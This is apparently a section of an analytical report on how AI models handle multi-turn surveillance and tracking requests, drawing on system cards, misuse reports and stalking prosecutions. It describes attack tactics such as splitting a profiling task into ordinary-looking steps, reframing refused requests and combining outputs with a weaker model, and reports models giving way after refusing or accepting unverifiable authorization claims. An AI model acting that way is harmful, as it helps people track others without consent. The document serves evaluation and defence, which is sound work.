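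Based on the numbers alone, this drop could be chance, but it is more believable because Anthropic noticed a similar tendency in a separate set of about 700 single-turn exchanges on ambiguous requests. Opus 4.6 tended to take technical questions at face value and ask for less clarification than Opus 4.5. For instance, when a user asked about machining a part related to firearms, Opus 4.6 began with general information on milling aluminium, while Opus 4.5 immediately raised the connection with firearms and gave no milling information. The two findings are not fully independent, since reviewers who had seen the tendency in one set may have looked for it in the other.

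But Opus 4.6 was sometimes stricter than Opus 4.5. It refused a question about which groups of people would suffer the fastest symptoms from a nerve agent in public places, which Opus 4.5 had answered as a question about emergency medicine. The difference seems to depend on the first message. Opus 4.6 can be stricter when that message contains a warning sign, but it answers sooner when the opening question is merely technical, and decomposition takes advantage of this.

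### Human testers and simulated users

The clearest advantage of simulated users is speed. If a person needed 20 minutes for each conversation, the 980 conversations would take about 327 hours, or roughly eight working weeks, and the testers would have to repeat the work for each older model in the comparison. Simulated users can hold many conversations at once, so a developer can run the whole suite on several versions of a model during training.

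Simulated users also make it possible to give different models nearly the same test. Scores from human-led conversations are hard to compare across models because testers differ in skill and learn from each attempt. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic combined automated conversations with detailed ones led by policy experts. It used grading rubrics to filter thousands of conversations, and people reviewed those that might have broken its rules. Anthropic described the results without giving pass rates. It reported that Opus 4 behaved much like the model before it, but that long conversations, and those the user presented as research or education, sometimes led to answers that were not clearly harmless.

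Random sampling probably gives more variation than one human tester would, because people fall into habits. But ten runs cover only a small part of the possible combinations. If a case had five personas, four situations and four tones, ten runs would cover at most 10 of the 80 combinations. More importantly, all of the variation stays within the specification. A simulated user carries out tactics that a policy expert has already thought of, while a human tester can notice something odd in an answer and abandon the plan to pursue it. The expert can then write that discovery into a new specification, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

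The simulated user's main weakness in the personas conversation is that it was unrealistic. It revealed its interest in fake accounts in the second turn, then reframed its request with "let me recalibrate and clarify the operational parameters". Few people write like this, and someone planning a manipulation campaign would have good reason to hide the purpose for longer. The early disclosure and the stilted wording probably made it easier for Opus 4.6 to recognise the conversation as an attack. Real users might also give up after two refusals, or start a new conversation in which the model has no record of them. A pass rate against simulated users may therefore overstate how well a model would resist skilled and patient people like those who wrote the MHJ jailbreaks.

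The simulated user's safety training could have a similar effect, because a model trained to avoid harmful requests may write weak ones. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4 against known jailbreak methods, Anthropic used an attacker model without safety training. For the Opus 4.6 conversations, Anthropic says only that the simulated user was Claude Opus 4.1, not whether that version had its usual safety training.

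Google also combines internal and external red teams with AI-assisted red-teaming, according to an update on its responsible AI work (Google, 2025). Google says on its *Responsibility & Safety* page that an internal Gemini team constantly runs automated attacks on Gemini. Trust and safety staff and outside raters also look for unknown problems in the Gemini app, according to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents. None of this is a controlled comparison of people and simulated users, which would require giving both the same objectives, number of turns and grader.

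### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes several multi-turn tests, but none follows Anthropic's format. The test closest in purpose covers self-harm and violent activities. Typically, no single message in its conversations reveals that the user may intend harm, but the conversation as a whole can make the intention clear. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on this test than earlier models. The method would suit surveillance very well, but OpenAI describes it only for those two subjects.

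OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a broader set, consist of conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. OpenAI reports the share of safe responses for each category of harm. It built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. These conversations are more realistic than those with simulated users. But if a test replays a recorded conversation, the user's later messages respond to an older model's answers and cannot adapt to the new model's. OpenAI does not present these benchmarks as a multi-turn test, and their scores cannot replace the results of one.

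OpenAI does have a separate multi-turn jailbreak test, in which automated attackers respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. OpenAI reports the results by number of attacker attempts rather than by risk area. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

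OpenAI's measure is much stricter than Anthropic's. A model that passes 95% of conversations would get through ten independent attempts without a failure only about 60% of the time, but on Anthropic's measure it would score 95% however many times each case ran. Anthropic could report a similar figure from its existing data by counting the share of cases that a model passed in all ten runs. That figure would be especially useful for surveillance, because someone determined to track another person can try again.

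Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives results from automated safety tests as increases or decreases in performance rather than as pass rates, so readers can't tell how often the model failed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is far longer. Its assessment of misuse risks has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The part on resistance to jailbreaks covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Neither part has a separate chapter on tracking and surveillance.

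Anthropic therefore seems to be the only one of the three companies that publishes multi-turn pass rates for tracking and surveillance. Outsiders can see when its models regress in this area, but they could miss a similar drop in an OpenAI or Google model. A published drop doesn't show that Anthropic's models are worse at this than its competitors' models, because there are no comparable figures for the others.

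## Surveillance requests in misuse reports and test conversations

OpenAI publishes no multi-turn score for surveillance, but it does report on accounts it has banned for misuse, including some whose users wanted help watching other people. These users were real people, unlike the simulated users in Anthropic's tests. But OpenAI chooses which cases to report, mostly summarises the requests instead of printing the conversations, and can rarely tell what the users did with the answers.

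### Requests for monitoring tools

The fullest case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025). OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators were promoting a social media monitoring tool. The operators wrote that the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram and picked out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also wrote that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these claims.

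The operators used ChatGPT for office work. They used it as a search engine to look up think tanks and politicians, and had it write sales descriptions of the tool. They also had it translate screenshots, some of which announced protests for the rights of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. One account used it to debug what looked like the tool's code. OpenAI describes no refusals in this case. It also saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, since the model most often named in the code for analysing the posts was Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

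The record therefore shows many requests spread over several accounts, but not that anyone split up the work to get around a refusal. People who sell software need translations, sales text and working code, and they would probably have asked for these separately anyway. Users can request a surveillance project in harmless-looking pieces without trying to deceive the model, so a model that checks only for signs of manipulation will miss some such projects.

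OpenAI's later reports describe narrower requests. The table draws on three of them: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026).

| Report | What the user wanted | What ChatGPT did | Requests described |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Promotional material and project plans for a "probe" to scan six platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content | OpenAI does not describe the answers, but says the user did not run the monitoring on ChatGPT | Several, for one product |
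| October 2025 | A proposal for comparing transport bookings with police records, to give warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk | OpenAI does not describe the answer, but says the user did not ask for help building the system | One proposal |
| October 2025 | The funding sources of an X account critical of the Chinese government; the organisers of a petition in Mongolia | Gave public information that included neither | One from each of two users |
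| February 2026 | The past interviews and interests of US broadcasters; the locations of federal offices | Answered from public sources | Many, alongside drafts of suspicious recruitment emails |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system to collect posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos and send alerts | Gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it | One, among many on other subjects |

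OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's answers about the X account and the petition contained only public information, which did not include the names or the funding sources. The model may have used good judgement and withheld them, or it may not have found them. If it didn't find them, a version with better search tools might answer the same question in full, and an agent that collects data for itself would be even more likely to do so.

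The June 2026 answer is easier to interpret. The user described the whole system, including its targets, in the request, so its purpose was clear without earlier turns. The model left out the part most specific to surveillance but helped with the rest. A strict grader could fault this compromise, because a system for watching people also has to store what it collects.

According to OpenAI, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused outright. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. This was an influence operation, but the user's other reports described profiling and harassing government critics, and using AI models on local computers to monitor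 people. Editing a report is ordinary office work, so a model would need to have the earlier plan in its context, or understand the campaign from the report itself, to recognise what this one was for.

The clearest sign that users deliberately split up harmful requests involves malware rather than surveillance. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes Russian-speaking malware developers whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. They then obtained separate pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in users' behavior rather than judging isolated exchanges, because many requests could be either innocent or abusive.

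### Two stalking prosecutions

Court cases against stalkers show the harm to victims much more clearly than they show a chatbot's part in it. The Star's *A US man was indicted for allegedly cyberstalking women* (2025) reports that a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig on 14 counts in December 2025, alleging that he had harassed and threatened more than ten women. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to a Justice Department notice listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

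Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* reports that prosecutors alleged ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his podcast and visit more gyms to find women. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that the indictment was repeating Dadig's own claim of encouragement. His guilty plea is strong evidence of what he did to the women, but not of what the model told him. FindLaw, a legal information site, notes that prosecutors did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing.

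Dadig's description suggests that he used ChatGPT many times, but these accounts don't give the order of his requests or the model's answers. Suggesting a gym to a lonely man who wants to meet people is usually unremarkable, but it is dangerous if he has been threatening women he met at gyms. The order matters because whether the model should have recognized this danger depends on what he had already told it.

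The record of the second case is longer but includes only the user's side. In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. He described his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went, his jealousy of other men, and his hope of getting back together. His messages soon turned to threats of rape and murder. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Police arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

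The file that investigators received contained Zhou's messages to ChatGPT but none of its replies, according to IT之家, so it doesn't show whether the model refused, consoled him or helped. Lopez (2026) therefore goes further than the record allows in writing, in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT to Plot Ex-Girlfriend's*, that Zhou used ChatGPT to orchestrate the crimes.

Zhou's messages show how a harmless detail can become dangerous. People often mention an ex-partner's favourite places after a breakup, so a model would have had no reason to object in March. After the threats, those were places where he might find her, even if he shared nothing new about her location. A model that then answered a question about her routine would be helping a stalker with information he had supplied himself.

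### A classifier of religion and ideology

Anthropic's test conversations include the model's replies, which these court records lack, though the company prints only extracts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, describes a simulated user who wanted a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity. The user first presented it as a tool for "predictive threat assessment", then as market analysis for tailored messages. Opus 4.8 replied, "A new label on the same artifact isn't a new request."

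The model was right about the program. Under either description, the classifier would infer a religion or an ideology from someone's posts, and the people classified would not have agreed to either use. A stated purpose is also a weak safeguard, because a user who obtains the program for marketing can then use it for threat assessment.

A classifier like this can harm people even when it is wrong about them. Suppose a religious minority makes up 2% of a population of 100,000, and the classifier is right about 95% of members and 95% of non-members. It would correctly label 1,900 of the 2,000 members, but it would also label 4,900 of the other 98,000 people as members, so about 72% of the people it listed would not belong to the minority. A threat assessment that used the list would put all 6,800 people under suspicion because of a religion that most of them don't have and that is no evidence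 of a threat.

Opus 4.8 offered to build audience models from information that people agree to let the company use to group them, such as stated preferences, groups they chose to join, and their engagement with the company's own content. This was a real change to the request, because the data would be different and the people who supplied it would have consented. But the safeguard is incomplete, because a company could rebuild part of the classifier from the permitted data. Someone's engagement with articles about a religious festival, for example, may reveal their religion almost as well as their posts do. The model would have to apply the same limit when the user later asks which audience groups to create.

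Anthropic's reviewers thought the exchange reflected a wider strength of Opus 4.8, which judged requests more by their potential harm than by the user's stated reason. In surveillance tests, it was more willing than Opus 4.7 to question a premise and to separate the legitimate parts of a mixed request from the harmful ones.

But the same model, Opus 4.8, accepted a new story in one of the child safety tests. An adult asked about setting up encrypted messaging with a minor, and the model warned against hiding communications from the child's parents. When the user then claimed to be the parent, the model accepted the claim without comparing it with the earlier messages, and explained how to switch the parental controls used for monitoring. Anthropic notes that such instructions are widely available and would give a bad actor little extra help.

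Selling the classifier to advertisers would not make it consensual, so the model could reject that purpose without deciding whether it was true. But a parent may properly change a child's controls, so the user's claim would have settled the question if true. Whether a surveillance request is acceptable often depends on claims like this, such as that the user owns the phone or that the other person has agreed to share their location. A model can't verify these claims, but it can check whether they fit what the user has already said.

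The reviewers also found that the model's refusals in surveillance and influence tests were often too long. They could prolong the exchange, and some revealed more than was needed to explain the decision. This can be a particular problem when a task is easy to split into parts, because the user can learn from a detailed list of objections what to leave out of the next request.

The classifier conversation is good evidence that the model resisted reframing in one case, but it provides little evidence about decomposition. The user openly described the harmful product, so the model could have refused after reading a single message. If the user had begun by asking for a list of religious and political categories, the model would have had much less evidence of the harmful purpose.

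### A taxonomy without the posts

The conversation in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a profiling taxonomy but refused to sort posts with it was closer to that second kind. Anthropic's reviewers praised the model based on their reading of the conversations rather than a clear rise in scores. Sonnet 5's multi-turn results were broadly similar to Sonnet 4.6's, and Anthropic had substantially revised the surveillance tests for this release.

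One argument for Sonnet 5's choice is that such frameworks are ordinary knowledge. Census forms list religions, political scientists publish schemes for classifying opinions, and content moderators work from written definitions of extremist speech. A taxonomy contains no one's name or posts. A model that refused to write one would fail many students and researchers, and a profiler could still find one in most university libraries.

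Applying the taxonomy to posts is different because the model would read what particular people had written and assign each of them a religion or an ideology. A model also saves a profiler the most work at this step, since one person could draft a list of categories in an afternoon but would need years to read a million posts. On this view, Sonnet 5 withheld the part that was both more harmful and harder to get elsewhere.

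The argument against is that the user can take the taxonomy to another model. The operators in OpenAI's February 2025 report used ChatGPT for the code while planning to analyse posts with an open model, and a profiler could likewise give Sonnet 5's taxonomy to an open model. There is also less difference now between a framework and a tool. Building a text classifier used to require programming and a large set of labelled examples, but a language model can often sort text using written definitions alone. A detailed taxonomy may therefore be most of a working classifier, in which case Sonnet 5 supplied much of what Opus 4.8 refused to build.

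An open model that can apply a taxonomy can probably write one too, which weakens this objection. Refusing the first step would then stop a profiler no more effectively than refusing the second. If the existence of other models justified helping with the taxonomy, it would equally justify classifying the posts. The line between helping and refusing has to depend on something else, mainly how much the taxonomy adds to what the user already has and what information the model had when it wrote it.

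Anthropic's one-sentence account does not settle either point. If the taxonomy only listed broad categories with short definitions, it added little. If it explained which kinds of remarks or habits placed a person in each category, it contained the method of inference, and the remaining work was mostly mechanical. The user's earlier messages matter just as much. A user who had already said that the categories were for sorting real people gave the model good reason to stop. If this came out only with the request to classify posts, the first answer was reasonable, and a grader should not fail it because of what the user revealed later.

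Sonnet 5's line is therefore defensible when a user asks for a general list with no known target, but hard to defend when a user openly asks for a detailed scheme to profile individuals.

After a model refuses to classify the posts, it must also avoid helping with that task indirectly. The user may ask it to sharpen the taxonomy's definitions or add rules for unclear cases. Although these requests, taken alone, are only about a framework, the conversation has shown what the framework is for, so improving it would help with the task the model just refused. A fixed rule that allows work on concepts and forbids applying them would still permit these requests.

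### Why surveillance splits into ordinary work

Some harmful tasks have a step that is dangerous in itself. Making a chemical weapon, for instance, requires technical instructions that few people need for any other reason, so a model can prevent much of the harm by refusing to give them in any context. Surveillance has some steps like this, such as writing software that secretly reads someone's messages. But many surveillance projects consist mainly of collecting, sorting, translating and summarising information, which are among the most common uses of a language model.

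Whether a request is harmful often depends on the target, which the model may never see. For example, a drinks company can use a program that collects public posts to find complaints about its products. Someone could use the same program to monitor a protest group by changing only the name in the search settings. A model asked to fix an error in the code may see only the faulty lines.

A lack of consent is even harder to detect. A spreadsheet of posts looks the same whether the writers agreed to take part in a study or don't know that anyone is collecting their posts. Users without consent are unlikely to say so, and those who have it often don't think to mention it. A model that treated silence about consent as a warning sign would refuse a lot of legitimate work.

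Combining answers can cause a harm that no single answer would cause. Suppose an anonymous writer lives in a city of a million people, and someone learns three facts about them, each true of one resident in a hundred. If the facts are independent, 10,000 people fit the first, 100 fit the first two, and only one fits all three. The third fact identifies the writer, though it is no more private than the first. Real facts usually overlap, so the number of matches falls more slowly.

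The evidence about the user's purpose accumulates in a similar way. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who start a certain kind of conversation intends to profile individuals. The user then asks for help collecting posts, writing categories, labelling the posts and grouping the labels by author. Assume that each of these requests is five times as likely to come from a profiler as from anyone else, and that each counts as separate evidence. The odds of a harmful purpose start at 1 to 999, and each request multiplies them by five:

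| Requests considered together | Odds of a harmful purpose | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| Four | 625 to 999 | 38% |

Judged alone, the fourth request gives a probability of only 0.5%, the same as the first. A model that considers the whole conversation has good reason to be cautious by then, even though no single message was more suspicious than the others. The numbers are invented, and in practice the probability would usually rise more slowly because real requests provide overlapping evidence. Caution would also affect innocent users, who at 38% would still be the majority of those who reached the fourth request.

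This makes it hard to choose when to refuse. If the model refuses the first request, nearly everyone it turns away has a legitimate purpose. If it waits until the purpose is clear, it may already have supplied most of the parts, and the user can finish the work alone or with another model. The parts may also be spread across several accounts, as they were in the February 2025 case.

A model can avoid some of this by asking who the subjects are and whether they have agreed before it begins. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 sometimes asked what the user would do with an artefact before starting work on it. The same question would have suited the surveillance test, where the answer might have shown whether the taxonomy was for a general study or for sorting particular people. Asking adds one message to an honest user's conversation. If a user lies, the model can compare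 that answer with what they request next.

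## The drop on tracking and surveillance in Claude Mythos 5.1

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did clearly worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in conversations about tracking and surveillance. It sometimes helped build an artefact before it knew what the artefact was for, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes asked first. Mythos 5 was only three months old, and Anthropic's reviewers had praised it for judging a conversation as a whole.

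### One model with two names

Mythos 5.1 differs from Claude Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, with extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.1 and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The relaxed safeguards don't concern surveillance, so there is no obvious reason for either version to be safer in that area.

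In its discussion of harmful requests, Anthropic sometimes uses "Mythos 5.1" for the core model and "Fable 5.1" for the model on claude.ai with its system prompt. A developer who uses Fable 5.1 through the API without a system prompt gets the same core model, though with Anthropic's production safeguards around it. A regression reported for "Mythos 5.1" could therefore also affect people outside the small group with access to the Mythos product.

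The June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were also a single model with different safeguards. The September card lists their core-model results separately. In multi-turn tests, the two scored 88% and 89% on child safety, and 58% and 54% on suicide and self-harm. Because the same model produced both scores in each pair, the differences are probably noise and give a rough idea of how much a score can vary by chance.

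### What reviewers praised in Mythos 5

According to Anthropic, the clearest strength reviewers found in Mythos 5 was that it considered the combined harm its answers could do. It refused to supply the last components of a covert influence campaign because of what it had already supplied. In violent extremism tests, simulated users tried to "start fresh" partway through a conversation, but Mythos 5 still took the earlier messages into account.

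However, neither published example involved surveillance, and the praise came from reading conversations rather than from a measured improvement. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic summarised the model's behaviour on harmful requests as similar to earlier models', with some regressions on suicide and self-harm.

### How far the score fell

Anthropic says the core model's multi-turn results in September were comparable to those of Mythos 5, but worse in tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The first three rows below are readings from a chart by Anthropic, and the last two come from tables in the card.

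| Risk area | Fable 5, appropriate response rate | Fable 5.1, appropriate response rate | Failures per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and surveillance | 96% | 73% | 4, then 27 |
| Biological weapons | 94% | 73% | 6, then 27 |
| Influence operations | 79% | 65% | 21, then 35 |
| Child safety | 88% | 84% | 12, then 16 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 58% | 60% | 42, then 40 |

The surveillance and influence rates almost certainly come from the core model, as the other rates do, because Anthropic reports the surveillance regression in that model. Scores can be compared only within a row, so the equal results on surveillance and biological weapons do not mean that Fable 5.1 is equally safe in both.

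The model went from failing about one in 25 surveillance conversations to failing more than one in four. That change is too large to call "comparable", though the word is fair for the child safety and self-harm results.

A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's margins of error for child safety and self-harm match tests of about 140 and 50 conversations, respectively. If the surveillance test had only 50 conversations per model, a difference of about 13 points would be statistically significant, and the measured difference is 23 points. The drop would be less certain if most of the failures came from a few test cases.

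The influence operations result may also be relevant to surveillance, because some of the test scenarios involve profiling dissidents and activists. Anthropic used 16 new scenarios for this area, with ten conversations each, and many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as classifying posts, debugging code or structuring data. A government needs much the same list of critics to discredit them as to watch them. Anthropic does not name influence operations among the areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse, and the published rate does not separate profiling from the other scenarios. Still, a 14-point drop in such closely related tests makes it less likely that the surveillance result came from a few odd cases.

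### Helping too early and giving way later

Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations to find out how the model's behaviour had changed. They reported two related patterns across several risk areas. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They did not consider either pattern pervasive.

Anthropic gives no example from the surveillance tests, but each pattern could cause a failure there. Suppose a user asks for a way to organise information about the members of a group. A model that helps too early would design the whole scheme before the user reveals that the members are activists who don't know about it. A model that gives way later would first refuse to profile the activists, then agree when the user calls the project academic research.

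The same fall in the score could come from either pattern, but the model would have to make the two mistakes at very different rates. Imagine that each test conversation contains one ambiguous opening request, followed by five attempts to change the model's mind. If helping too early were the only problem, the model would have to make that mistake in 27% of conversations to score 73%. If giving way were the only problem, and r were the chance of it at each attempt, the score would be

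(1 − r)⁵ = 0.73,

which gives r ≈ 6%. A model could therefore withstand about 94% of the individual attempts and still fail more than a quarter of the conversations.

The two problems also need different corrections. A model that helps too early needs to ask more questions at the start, which would affect many innocent users. If the model instead refuses and later gives in, making it keep to its refusals would mainly affect users it has refused. Anthropic could show which problem was more common by publishing the turn at which each failed conversation first went wrong.

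Reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to go along with a harmful request when its framing could make it seem legitimate. In violent extremism tests, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and roleplay framings in Claude Opus 5, released in July.

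Despite these findings, Mythos 5.1 may still have been able to recognise where a conversation was heading, the ability for which reviewers praised Mythos 5. A model can recognise this and still continue, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in its extremism test. Anthropic describes the weakness in Mythos 5.1 as difficulty carrying a safety judgement through a long conversation, which suggests that in at least some cases the model made the right judgement and then failed to keep to it.

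### The steps that Mythos 5.1 still refused

Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 still refused the most harmful operational steps, even when it had helped too much with other parts of a task. In one influence test, it helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign, but then refused to write a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts, which would have made them look like independent people.

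The score ignores severity, so if most of the new failures were minor, it could fall a long way with little increase in serious harm. This could explain why Anthropic's reviewers called the regressions modest even though the surveillance score fell by 23 points. Anthropic does not publish how many failures were minor and how many were serious, so we cannot tell from the drop how much the danger increased.

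Refusing the final step also protects less when the user can get that step elsewhere. The September card gives an example from a cybersecurity exercise. In ten sessions, testers tried to get a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, by asking Fable 5.1 for separate pieces without showing it the target or the overall goal. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it.

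Six of the sessions produced no working exploit. In three others, a weaker model assembled an exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the last session, on a well-known flaw from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components as ordinary programming tasks in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the part that directed the attack at its target.

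Anthropic stresses that the testers needed a lot of manual work and that the second model supplied the critical steps. It also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. These points make the exercise less alarming as a cybersecurity result.

Splitting work between the two models would be more worrying in surveillance, because a weaker model could probably apply a finished profiling scheme, such as Sonnet 5's taxonomy, even though it may lack the skill to turn general code into an attack. Mythos 5.1's refusal of the most harmful steps is therefore less reassuring here than in areas where the last step is also the hardest.

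### Possible causes

Anthropic does not give a cause for the surveillance result. Its other tests make some explanations more likely than others.

The core model's harmless response rate on single-turn requests fell from 97.09% (±0.20 points) for Mythos 5 to 94.67% (±0.73 points) for Mythos 5.1, so harmful answers rose from 2.9% to 5.3% of requests. The simplest explanation for the drop on tracking and surveillance would be that Mythos 5.1 had become worse at refusing harmful requests of every kind.

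But the single-turn drop seems to have come mostly from other subjects. Anthropic compared the new model with Opus 5, which had scored 96.34%, and found that most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. Disordered eating and targeted violence contributed less, and Anthropic does not mention surveillance.

The published figures suggest, but do not prove, that surveillance answers changed much less in the single-turn test than in conversations. The single-turn test covers 16 policy areas. If surveillance is one of them and all have equal weight, a 23-point drop in that area would lower the overall rate by 23/16, or about 1.4 points. The whole gap with Opus 5 was only about 1.7 points, and illegal substances made up most of it. The remainder is too small to include a surveillance drop of that size, unless another area improved enough to offset it.

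The answers about illegal substances may still help explain the drop on tracking and surveillance. In those answers, Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one case, it declined to give the dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict.

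The same habit could be more harmful in a conversation about surveillance. A model might refuse to profile someone, then explain what a profile usually contains and offer to help with a general template. The user could then keep asking for more detail without repeating the refused request. However, Anthropic had seen this habit in earlier models too, so it could explain the regression only if it had become more common in surveillance conversations or the related detail had become more useful.

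Another possibility is that Anthropic trained the model too hard against unnecessary refusals. Its over-refusal rate did fall, from Mythos 5's 0.03% to zero. But Mythos 5 scored 96% on surveillance while refusing only three in 10,000 harmless requests, so a model can evidently avoid nearly all unnecessary refusals and still handle these conversations well.

However, the over-refusal test cannot rule out the explanation. Once a model answers every harmless request in the set, its score stays the same even if it becomes more willing to help. The test also uses requests that are proper to answer, while the outcome of a surveillance conversation often depends on requests whose purpose is unclear. A better test would give both models ambiguous surveillance requests and count how often each asked about consent or purpose before helping.

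The best-supported explanation is that Mythos 5.1 accepted users' claims too readily. The reviewers' finding about legitimising framings is direct evidence of this. The September card also reports a separate automated behavioural audit, in which another model tests how the audited model behaves in simulated situations. In this audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and it cooperated somewhat more with misuse.

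Greater trust in users would matter more in surveillance than in most areas, because many surveillance requests depend on claims about consent, which a model cannot check. By contrast, no claim about consent would make instructions for a biological weapon acceptable, although a false claim to be a researcher might help someone obtain them.

This explanation has two weaknesses. The audit's finding about authorization compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, while the surveillance regression is measured against Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic could test the explanation by running each surveillance case on both Mythos models, with and without the user's claims about consent and authority. If the gap between the models nearly disappeared without the claims, trust in users would be the likely cause. If the gap remained,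 the more likely causes would be helping too early or giving too much related detail.

A change in the test could also affect the comparison. After releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn surveillance tests for the release of Sonnet 5 at the end of June. The drop measures a change in the model only if Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 faced the same cases.

### Earlier and later Claude models

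The published record contains no clear surveillance regression before Mythos 5.1. The table lists the releases in order. Each result is relative to the earlier model named beside it, and Anthropic changed the tests over time, so the rows do not form a continuous series.

| Model and release | Compared with | Multi-turn result for surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 4% of conversations failed, against 3%; within the margin of error |
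| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | No statistically significant difference |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No surveillance regression named in the Transparency Hub |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Reviewers found it more willing to question a premise |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Broadly similar overall; reviewers praised its handling of the taxonomy |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Multi-turn behaviour in line overall; no separate surveillance result in the summary |
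| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5 | Worse |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Opus 5 | Worse |

Opus 4.7 is the closest precedent because it readily accepted benign or professional framings, much as reviewers later found Mythos 5.1 did. But the examples in its Transparency Hub entry do not involve surveillance, so they show only that the general weakness had appeared before.

Anthropic also found that Opus 5's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable when the model was trying to reduce harm. In a long conversation, extra detail in an early answer can cause a fail where there would otherwise have been a pass, even if the model refuses at the same point as before. Anthropic still judged Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour to be in line with that of Opus 4.8.

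Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic reported that the new model did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. The executive summary of its system card does not give the size of either drop. A second drop in tracking and surveillance suggests that the Mythos 5.1 result was not a fluke.

The coincidence is not very strong evidence by itself. The Opus 4.6 tests covered ten risk areas. If the later tests covered about as many, and Opus 5.5 had become worse in two of them at random, there would be about a 20% chance that surveillance was one of them. The results are also not fully independent, because the same company trained the models and designed the tests.

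The other results for Opus 5.5 make a shared cause somewhat more likely. As with Mythos 5.1, its harmless response rate on single-turn requests was lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Both new models did worse than their predecessors on single questions about drugs and on longer conversations about surveillance. A training change that made them more forthcoming with practical detail could have caused both problems, but Anthropic does not report one.

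On biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5, while Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5. This is evidence that Anthropic's newer models had not become less careful in every kind of long conversation. Perhaps Anthropic corrected the biology problem before it released Opus 5.5 but had not yet corrected the surveillance problem. The older models' different performance could also explain the results, since each newer model is compared with its predecessor.

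Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 later in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Their Transparency Hub summaries do not include multi-turn surveillance scores. The summaries cover only selected tests, so the omission is not evidence of a recovery or a further drop.

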